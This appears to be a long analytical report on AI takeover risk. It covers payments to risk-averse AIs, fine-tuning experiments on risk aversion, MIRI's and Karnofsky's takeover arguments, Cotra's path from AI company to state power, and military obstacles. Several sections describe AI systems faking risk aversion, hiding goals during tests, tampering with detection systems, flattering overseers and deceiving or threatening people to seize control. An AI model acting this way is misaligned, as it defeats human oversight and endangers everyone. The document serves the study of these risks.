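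The reply is that the same calculation leaves humans with at most 2% of the pot in this example, and less if the AI became stronger or war became less destructive. A peaceful settlement on those terms might be hard to distinguish from a takeover. Someone who agrees with Barnett could answer that 2% of a future economy a hundred times larger than today's would be twice what humanity has now. But people would then depend on the AI to honour a deal that it could break with little loss to itself. Goldstein thinks that strategic models stop being useful at this extreme, and compares the situation to humans stepping on an ant-hill.

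### Paying a risk-averse AI

A strong AI can demand most of the pot in these examples because it is risk-neutral. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill propose making AIs risk-averse. Developers would still try to give their AIs good goals, but would also train them to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. If an AI turned out to be misaligned anyway, people could secure its cooperation by offering it a small amount of resources.

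A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over would have to be offered more than half the universe not to fight, and more still if it doubted that people would keep their word. If it thought there was a 51% chance that they would, the share offered, x, would have to satisfy 0.51x > 0.5, so it would have to exceed 98% of the universe. An AI that received close to that much might soon be able to seize the rest. The AI would also have good reason not to believe such an offer.

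Thornley and MacAskill's main example is an AI that values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The value is 0 when the AI has nothing and approaches 1 as its wealth grows, but never exceeds 1. The AI values $100 at 0.63 and $500 at 0.99, so the rest of the universe can add no more than 0.01 beyond the first $500. The 0.01 in the exponent is the coefficient of risk aversion, written α.

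If a failed rebellion leaves this AI with nothing and a successful one gives it practically unlimited wealth, a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An offer of x dollars that it expects to receive with 51% probability is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51 = 1/51,

x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.2.

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. For an AI that discounts future money by 10% a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill estimate that this wage is around 0.1% of what leading AI companies charge for the use of their best models.

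The same steps give a general formula. If the AI puts its chance of being paid at q and its chance of winning at p, the offer has to exceed

(1/α) × ln[q/(q − p)].

The minimum offer is inversely proportional to α. If α is 10,000 times smaller, at 0.000001, the minimum in the main example rises to $3.93 million, which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $3.94 million. That is a wage of about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a superintelligence's work. The table shows how the minimum offer changes with the two probabilities.

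| AI's estimate of its chance of winning | AI's estimate of its chance of being paid | Minimum offer, α = 0.01 | Minimum offer, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | $0.81 million |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | $2.40 million |
| 98% | 99% | $460 | $4.60 million |
| 99% | 99% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

This greatly reduces both of Fearon's problems. People who are badly wrong about the AI's strength can pay ten times the minimum and still spend little. If the AI's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%, they can keep the peace with a slightly higher wage instead of a larger share of the world. Small promises are also easier to believe than large ones, and developers can build a record of keeping them. Thornley and MacAskill suggest supporting that record with company policies on honesty towards AIs, a charitable trust that meets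 AIs' reasonable requests, or the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. They concede that trust will still be difficult, because developers control most of what an AI sees and often present it with fictional offers.

Because the deal is so cheap, someone else might also be able to buy the AI's cooperation. The shape of the AI's utility function protects the developer against this. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will pay it $394 and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay, the outsider cannot outbid the developer even by offering the universe. The likelihood of payment matters far more to such an AI than the amount. The protection would fail if an outsider became more credible than the developer, for example after the developer had broken a promise.

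More risk aversion is not always better. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a choice between a 51% chance of the $394 wage and a 99% chance of stealing $10. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 chooses the wage, but a much more risk-averse one would try to steal the $10. Developers would therefore aim to keep risk aversion within a range, though a wide one.

### AIs that expect to win

The last row of the table shows that the proposal stops working once an AI thinks it is at least as likely to win as to be paid. No amount of money then makes cooperation the better choice. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and rely on AIs that are not yet so confident. These may include the same AI earlier in training, when it might suspect that an apparent opportunity to take over is a test, or that a monitor is watching.

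This supports Mallen's objection that payment might only delay a takeover attempt until it is more likely to succeed. An AI with a good wage and a 99% chance of receiving it would wait until its chance of winning was about 99%. The value of the delay depends on how people use the time.

The plan is to pay AIs for safety work, and risk aversion greatly lowers the price. Thornley and MacAskill consider a safety task that would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe as payment, while the risk-averse AI in their main example would require $1.99. People could also pay AIs to find security flaws, monitor other AIs or reveal the signals that AIs use to collude.

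Alignment research, the work that matters most, is harder to buy because people often cannot tell good research from bad. An AI might hand in a plan that looks sound but does not work. People could instead pay later, once they can judge the work. If that took five years, the payment would have to rise from $394 to about $633 to make up for the wait.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a risk-averse AI could prefer flattering advice, which people would certainly accept, to honest advice, which they might reject. Thornley replied that the AI should receive its wage either way, as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. It could also earn a bonus if people later found its research was good. Honest advice would therefore pay at least as much as flattery, and sometimes more.

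That works only if honesty doesn't put the AI's wage at risk. A wage worth $500 already gives the AI in the main example 99.3% of its maximum possible satisfaction, so even an unlimited bonus adds less than 0.7 percentage points. If honest advice raised its chance of losing the wage by just 1 percentage point, perhaps because its developers disliked the advice, the AI would do better to flatter them. Higher wages make this problem worse, although Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying well above the minimum as a margin for error. An AI with the smaller risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001 would care much more about a bonus of a few million dollars. So the level of risk aversion that makes peace cheapest is not the best level for encouraging honest research with bonuses.

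Extreme caution could also give an AI a new motive for seizing power. In one of the proposal's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, and it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an AI might want control of the world to rule out disasters. Thornley and MacAskill answer that it would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it, and that its wages would let it soften one. They imagine a 20% chance of a disaster that successful rebellion would prevent. If the AI rebels, there is a 10% chance of a disaster it can do nothing about. If it cooperates, that chance is 9.8%, because in the other cases it can spend its wages on softening the disaster. The AI therefore still cooperates. They admit that this answer has limits, and advise against combining this kind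 of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising human welfare. Such an AI might disobey any instruction it thought slightly raised the risk of a terrible future.

### Whether the training would work

All this assumes that developers can make an AI risk-averse and that it will stay that way. A scheming AI that already wanted vast resources when training began could fake risk aversion by choosing the cautious option in every exercise, then rebel after deployment. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that developers would be "in trouble" in that case.

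Thornley and MacAskill think AIs are less likely to fake risk aversion than to scheme in other ways. An AI that wanted paperclips could keep wanting them, as long as it wanted them in a way that made small payments attractive. Developers can also calculate exactly which gamble a risk-averse agent should choose, whereas they often cannot tell whether an AI has truly followed a complicated instruction. The training may also be quick. In one experiment that Thornley and MacAskill cite, 32 examples were enough to make the language model GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. If AIs learn caution before they are able to scheme, they may never have a reason to fake it. But GPT-4o had no hidden plan of its own, so the experiment cannot show that a far more capable model would also learn caution before it could scheme.

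A clever AI might also find reasons to abandon its preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill chose their utility function partly to prevent this. Some risk-averse agents will accept a long series of gambles even though they would refuse each one on its own, so they might come to act as if they were risk-neutral. An agent with this utility function that would refuse each of a set of independent gambles would also refuse the whole set. Its choices also don't depend on how much money it already has, so being paid wages would not make it more willing to take risks.

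The remaining problem is that developers can afford to train an AI on real gambles only if the prizes are small, and they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned with small prizes carries over to enormous ones in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices with astronomically large prizes. In these choices, a "Cooperate" option offered a moderate payoff with higher probability, and a "Rebel" option offered a far larger payoff with lower probability. The training and test stakes differed by as much as 98 orders of magnitude.

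Before training, the model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. The researchers compared several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, raised the rate to around 70%.
- "Tie training", a variant that includes questions where the best options are exactly equal in value, also reached around 70%.
- Direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reached 52%.
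- Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, reached 39%.

They found similar effects in four other models. They also trained a separate model to score answers, and it scored properly risk-averse reasoning higher in 99.6% of comparisons, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion can generalise, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even the best-trained models chose to rebel in about a third of cases, and an AI with many opportunities to take over would need to refuse practically all of them. The questions were also hypothetical, and the models had no hidden goals that a real rebellion would have served. The results are therefore better evidence about whether risk aversion generalises than about whether a scheming AI would learn it.

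Teaching caution as part of an AI's character may improve on these methods. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models of between 9 and 31 billion parameters to behave as if they had been given these descriptions, using open-ended situations instead of the benchmark's menus of numbered gambles. The results on the benchmark were competitive with Zhang's. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the two Qwen models made the desired choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, against 46% to 57% for the older methods. The older methods did as well or better on the two Gemma models. After character training, the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question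 that tested for the right degree of caution.

As a side effect, the training strengthened all four models' preference for immediate reward over later reward. An AI with this stronger preference might be less inclined to plan a takeover far in the future, but it would also be less interested in selling research for a bonus that people could pay only after years of checking its work.

Leading models may already be somewhat cautious without any such training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average value a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the share rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it rose from 10% to 24%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The researchers do not know why the leading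 models differ. These models may have copied human habits from their training data, or safety training may have made them more careful when more is at stake.

The effect is in an encouraging direction but far smaller than the proposal needs. Thornley and MacAskill's less risk-averse AI, whose cooperation costs $3.94 million, would accept a guaranteed payment of about $693,000 in place of an even chance of $10 million or nothing, giving up 86% of the gamble's average value.

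## The case that a fast takeover would leave no contest

An AI that is more confident of succeeding at a takeover than of being paid will not cooperate for any wage. Some researchers expect AIs to become that confident soon after they become dangerous at all, which would leave little or no time when either side could win a fight. A failed takeover attempt would then come too late to help, if it came at all. MIRI holds the most uncompromising version of this view. Others reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any single AI is much more intelligent than a person.

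### Why people would lose to a superintelligence

MIRI begins by arguing that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Its example is the board game Go, where programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any records of human games, surpassed every human player after three days of training. MIRI also gives physical reasons to expect AI to surpass humans in other fields. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could become. An AI that was good at AI research could also improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same, faster.

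MIRI imagines a superintelligence as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. MIRI accepts that technology also needs experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. But it expects a superintelligence to need fewer of them, because it could plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. The superintelligence might also use tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than human-sized equipment. MIRI compares the resulting war to one between a modern army and an eleventh-century one. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

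The weakest part of this argument is the claim that AIs pass quickly through the human range. Critics replied that Go is unusual, and that AI took far longer to go from passable to superhuman in chess, mathematics and programming. A defender of the essay suggested a milder claim, that AI usually outcompetes people at a task within a few years of becoming competitive at it. The difference matters because AIs of roughly human ability could spend those years monitoring other AIs, finding security flaws and doing safety research. One critic thought such a period, if it lasted three years, would make a takeover about a third as likely. Defenders doubt that companies would use the time well enough.

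### Hidden aims and a single chance

MIRI expects a superintelligence to conceal its aims until it can win. MIRI thinks this takes little subtlety, since even fairly unintelligent people can behave well until they get a chance to take power. The AI could also prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work. If it had ten independent plans, each with a 20% chance of success, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. But real plans would share computers, human helpers and a secret, so people who discovered one might find the others, and the true figure could be much lower.

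MIRI also distrusts tests, because an AI could hide its intentions during them. Developers need to know what an AI would do if it were able to take over, but they can safely test it only in situations where it is not. Similarly, watching how someone uses power in a board game, when they know they are being watched, reveals little about how they would use it in government.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, describes this as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers gather all their experience before the gap, but their methods must work on the first attempt after it. With most technologies, engineers can learn from failures and try again, but here nobody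 would be left to do so.

This argument doesn't depend on a fast take-off. One defender of MIRI's position compares the problem to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up, it eventually becomes able to burn the city down, and whatever its owner learned from the harmless hatchling has to hold for the adult. A critic answered that conditions change for almost everything people build, and that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The change matters only if it affects the machine. Gaining the ability to take over might make little difference to an AI that is not working against its developers, but it is decisive for one that is hiding its goals, whose good behaviour in earlier tests is very weak evidence of what it will do later. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether developers can discover that an AI is scheming while it is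 still weak, which a failed takeover attempt would reveal.

### Deals without a balance of power

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to bargaining with an AI that aims to preserve itself, whether by design or through instrumental convergence. While such an AI is useful to people and too weak to defeat them, both sides can gain from a deal. Such deals hold as long as neither side can be sure of winning a fight, as with two nuclear powers that could each destroy the other. They are likely to fail once one side finds a reliable way to win.

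A simple inequality shows why. Suppose an AI cares only about survival. Let s be the chance that people eventually shut it down if it keeps the deal, and let p be its chance of surviving by attempting a takeover. It keeps the deal as long as

1 − s > p.

If there is a 5% chance that people will shut it down, the AI keeps the deal until its chance of winning passes 95%. A higher wage doesn't change that threshold unless the money makes the AI less likely to be shut down. People could lower the chance of a shutdown themselves, but only by giving up some of their ability to switch the AI off, which is part of their safety margin.

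This also explains why the bargaining model, in which some deal is better than war whenever war is destructive, may not help. The model assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. They could divide money or territory, but if people keep a working off-switch, the AI is never entirely safe, and if people give it up, they can no longer enforce the deal. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that AIs would keep needing people. Predators would starve if they wiped out their prey, but developers design AIs to do the work that people do, so AIs may be more like an invasive species that displaces a native one.

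The inequality behind Bengio and colleagues' argument that deals will break down can also favour an early contest. They note that an AI facing imminent replacement has little to lose, so it may act without being sure of success. They suggest that developers could fake such a replacement to see whether an AI reveals malicious goals by trying to escape, though only with extreme care and in a sealed environment.

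### Winning by numbers

AIs might not need to be superintelligent to win. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no more capable than people could win by outnumbering them. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained a model has enough hardware to run a great many copies:

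copies running for a year = computing power used in training / computing power one copy uses in a year.

Karnofsky assumed that a developer would build the first human-level AI around 2036. Using figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that the developer could run several hundred million copies of it. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so their numbers might reach billions.

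If each copy needed ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would still be tens of millions of them. The argument is more vulnerable in its assumption that the copies would act together, which Karnofsky makes for the sake of argument. If they did, a balance of power between companies or countries would give people little protection, and the outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. Critics expect many different AIs working for competing firms, and even a small difference in goals could break up an alliance between them. But copies of a single model might well share its goals, and the world may come to rely on only a few models.

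Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would also find ways around people switching off the servers. They might persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property and hardware for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work while using them for something else. Most AIs would behave well until they could act together, just as people who want a revolution mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks.

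If that prediction is right, an early failed takeover is less likely, because the AIs with the least chance of success would mostly hold back. But humans may respond better than the comparison with revolutions suggests. People in a civil war have competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so people who saw one coming would have an unusually good reason to unite against it.

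### From an AI company to a state

Even hundreds of millions of copies would start out on hardware that belongs to someone else. *Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) describes one way they might gain power from there. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on human feedback and takes only basic precautions. Alex learns to appear safe because that earns the best ratings. Magma then runs many copies of Alex to do scientific research, its staff lose track of the details, and seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to achieve almost any goal it might have. Cotra called this exact scenario very unlikely and used it to isolate what would happen without better precautions. At the time, she put the chance of AI powerful enough to transform society within ten years at more than 5%.

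By August 2026, after helping investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, Cotra had a more specific path in mind and a much shorter timescale. AIs would first gain control of the company that develops them, then later gain state power. She expected agents to be capable of the first step, a lasting covert operation inside an AI company, within about six months, but she did not predict a complete takeover by then.

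#### AI automates AI research

The path is fastest if AIs do most of the work of developing better AIs. AI's contribution to this work has already begun to speed up progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible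 interpretations.

METR's findings prompted the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

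For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI must lead to a larger or faster one. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three links. Better AI has to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce better AI. A shortage of chips for experiments could weaken the middle link. The doubling in speed happened without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the strongest version of this objection, but Davidson thinks chips could still become a bottleneck later. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

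Judgement may be a bottleneck too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI companies can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but it is much harder to check its choice of research direction this way.

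#### Misaligned AIs gain control of their developer

In Cotra's version, AIs set up copies of themselves without the company's knowledge and tamper with the systems that should detect these copies. The company keeps buying chips and training better models, and the hidden AIs recruit those models, which are better at concealment. As the company hands over more of its work to AIs, the group gains control of the company's operations and the training of future AIs.

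This requires misaligned AIs to cooperate for a long time without leaving evidence that people notice and understand. They must also solve an alignment problem of their own, which is to make sure that newer, more capable models share their aims. If they cannot, each new model may become a rival or report them. Developers could slow the process by keeping agents apart, storing records where no agent can edit them, and having people or unrelated models check each training run. Such checks take time, and a company whose rivals are automating research will be tempted to drop them.

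#### Governments and armies come to depend on AI

The hidden group would gain little from controlling the company if customers could easily manage without the company's systems. Cotra's path therefore depends on governments and armed forces widely adopting those systems before anyone discovers the problem. Karnofsky thinks this would happen by default, since organisations have strong economic reasons to use AI in management decisions and to operate vehicles, robots and military drones.

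This stage is probably the slowest. Public bodies take time to buy and install new systems, and they could slow the process further by using several suppliers and keeping staff who can do the work without AI. A takeover like this would be fast only at the end, after a long period in which people might have stopped it if they had known about it. The superintelligence MIRI describes could skip most of this stage by inventing its own weapons.

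#### Hard power follows

In the final stage, AIs use their positions in governments and armies to take control of weapons, territory or industry. This assumes that human operators could not cut them off in time and that the AIs could keep their power supplies and data centres running. If robots were still limited, AIs would also have to rely on human labour for a while. Bengio and colleagues suggest that AIs could influence leaders, pay people to do tasks or hack into critical infrastructure. Each of these methods involves people who might refuse or tell others.

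### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, so a year from now models would complete tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks.

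The trend has held up better than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. Whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks remains untested, and if they were, the doubling time could change.

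Equal multiples of task length also do not always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to what METR assumed, so this affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

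Forecasting AI progress has been difficult even for people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released ten weeks earlier, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original median, but it had by then moved to harder tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

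Test results may also overstate what AIs can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the extrapolated and internal horizons both doubled every 3.6 months, AI's performance in real work would lag behind its test performance by about a year and a half. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the extrapolations predict, so the lag could lengthen.

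Time horizons are good evidence that AI is getting rapidly better at technical work, including the work that would automate AI research, but they are much weaker evidence about takeover. METR's tasks don't involve opponents who change their defences, and a model that fails half the time can usually try again, which a covert operation may not allow. If an operation consisted of ten tasks, each with an even chance of success and no second try, its chance of success would be about one in a thousand. Time horizons also don't measure whether a model would try to take over.

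Cryptography provides a different kind of evidence. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had recently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and had always been there. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

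The discovery shows that AI can help find unknown flaws in defences that people have relied on for years, and that unreleased models can have important abilities that outsiders learn about only when a company discloses them. Both facts make the safety margin harder to judge. The repair is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A takeover that lasted days or weeks would be over before such a repair was complete.

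But these findings came from researchers looking for weaknesses, not from AIs acting against people. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the details before any known attack used them. The companies are withholding their methods, so it is unclear how much human guidance the models needed. Breaking some encryption would help an AI steal data or move between computers, but the AI would still have to avoid detection and gain control of physical resources.

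### What speed does to an early warning

A warning is useful only if people can act on it before a stronger AI arrives. Suppose AIs become capable of a decisive takeover four doublings of ability after the first failed attempt. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, people have a little over 14 months. If they need a year to agree on restrictions and enforce them, they finish about two months early. If automated research halves the doubling time, they have only about seven months, and the restrictions come almost five months too late. The same response can therefore succeed or fail depending on the pace of progress, though nobody knows how many doublings separate a hopeless attempt from a decisive one, and time horizons may not be the right measure of that gap.

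In the two-stage model of the risk, c must therefore include only the responses that take effect in time. If people would act on half of all failures but only a fifth of their responses would come soon enough, c falls from 50% to 10%. With the other numbers unchanged, an early attempt then helps only if its chance of success is at most 2.8%, down from 12.5%. If no response would come in time, the attempt only adds risk. Haste also makes a superficial response more likely. In Cotra's 2022 story, Magma stops an attempted takeover and penalises the model, Alex, for it in training. She thought this would probably make Alex more patient and its later behaviour harder to read.

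The main reply is that weaker AIs exist before stronger ones. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to improve steadily rather than all at once. METR's data are consistent with this, since horizons grew over 20 months through a series of released models, each of which came before any that could win easily. Fast progress might also encourage early takeover attempts. When developers replace their models every few months, a misaligned model has little time to pursue its goals, so by the inequality above, even a small chance of success may justify an attempt.

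The reply is weaker if a model expects its successor to share its goals, or thinks it can ensure this during training. Helping the successor is then safer than fighting, and the AIs on Cotra's path do this. A company may also use a model internally for months before the public learns what it can do, so the period in which takeover attempts would fail could pass almost entirely inside a few companies. A model might even pass through this stage in a single training run, without ever having an opportunity to act, much as AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman Go in three days.

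MIRI's own policy proposal would make an early failure more useful. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI development. This would require them to locate the relevant hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites and settle in advance who can order a shutdown. The switch is meant to make it possible to halt all work on superintelligence, but MIRI adds that the same system could help with more limited accidents. If people could stop development within days of a failed attempt, even a gap of seven months would give them time to investigate before deciding whether to resume.

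## The case that humans still hold a wide margin

Cotra's path to takeover ends with AIs using their positions in governments and armies to gain control of weapons and territory. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) argues that this last step is much harder than the people who describe it tend to assume. Steckler works at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, and once commanded a US Army attack helicopter company. He thinks recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked companies deserve serious concern, but he doubts that they are early signs of AIs overthrowing governments by force. A superintelligence might overcome any one of the obstacles he lists, but it would have to overcome them all, and the physical ones would take long enough for people to become much more alert to the danger.

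### Three routes to hard power

In Steckler's account, an AI could seize weapons that already exist, build its own, or get armies not to fight.

In most takeover stories, an AI seizes existing weapons, usually drones and other systems that the armed forces have already put under AI control. But the US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad in about 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of fighter aircraft and bombers, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. People generally operate this equipment by hand, keep it under guard and don't connect it to the internet. Steckler's own company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

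Even drones still depend on people. The "AI-enabled" drones now in service rely largely on human pilots, and their AI is narrow software, not a general-purpose model. Someone has to switch on a small drone, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults. Before AIs could take over the arsenal, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with technology that is still theoretical.

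An AI that wanted its own weapons could set up autonomous factories, take over existing automated ones, or persuade enough people to do the manufacturing. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives an idea of the difficulty. To mass-produce autonomous drones, the Pentagon would have to greatly expand manufacturing and replace Chinese components with substitutes that don't yet exist. An AI might not share the Pentagon's objection to Chinese parts, but it would have to place very large orders without anyone discovering that it was the customer. The superintelligence that MIRI describes might invent weapons that need far less industry, so this argument is less convincing to anyone who thinks such inventions are likely.

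An AI could make armies stand down by threatening, extorting or cajoling political and military leaders. It could also take control of something so dangerous, such as the US nuclear arsenal, that fighting back seemed too risky. Leaders would have to order their forces to stand down, and the forces would have to obey. Countries have surrendered after limited losses before. The Existential Risk Observatory, a research group, points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of its population of 9 million.

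The comparison is weaker than the percentage makes it look, because the German army was already in the country and could have bombed more cities. An AI that made a similar threat would need a way to carry it out or a very convincing bluff. But the comparison still exposes a gap in Steckler's inventory. Even if tanks and helicopters may be safe from hackers, the public depends on electricity, water and payments, and a government with an intact army might still give in to an AI that could switch these off.

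People operate the weapons, run the factories and give the orders, so an AI could try to pay or deceive them. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire whoever it needed. But any recruit could report it. If an AI hired 50 people and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The AI could lower that figure by giving each person an innocent-looking task and hiding who the employer was, though this would be easier when renting servers than when moving tanks.

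### How fast armies come to depend on AI

Steckler's inventory describes the military in 2026, but the US government wants the military to use more AI. The White House has called on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, and the Pentagon has told its departments to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

Steckler expects this to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. Until 2019, the Defense Department's system for commanding nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology. In an earlier study, Steckler attributes such delays to entrenched habits, slow political and bureaucratic processes and a run-down industrial base, and finds that these would hold AI back in peacetime and even in a limited war.

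According to the same study by Steckler, a total war with a rival such as China would remove most of the barriers, because leaders would pay for more research, shorten reviews and push new tools on every level of the organisation. Some technical and industrial problems would remain. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, raised a similar worry in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He argues that militaries do not necessarily want to take humans out of decisions, but that competition in war may push them to do it. So the part of the margin that comes from bureaucracy could disappear in a major war, when leaders would also have the least time to check what their AIs were doing.

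The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is a partial test. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the campaign made AI central to American warfighting. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a military platform from the software company Palantir. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people can check targets at the same time.

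One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

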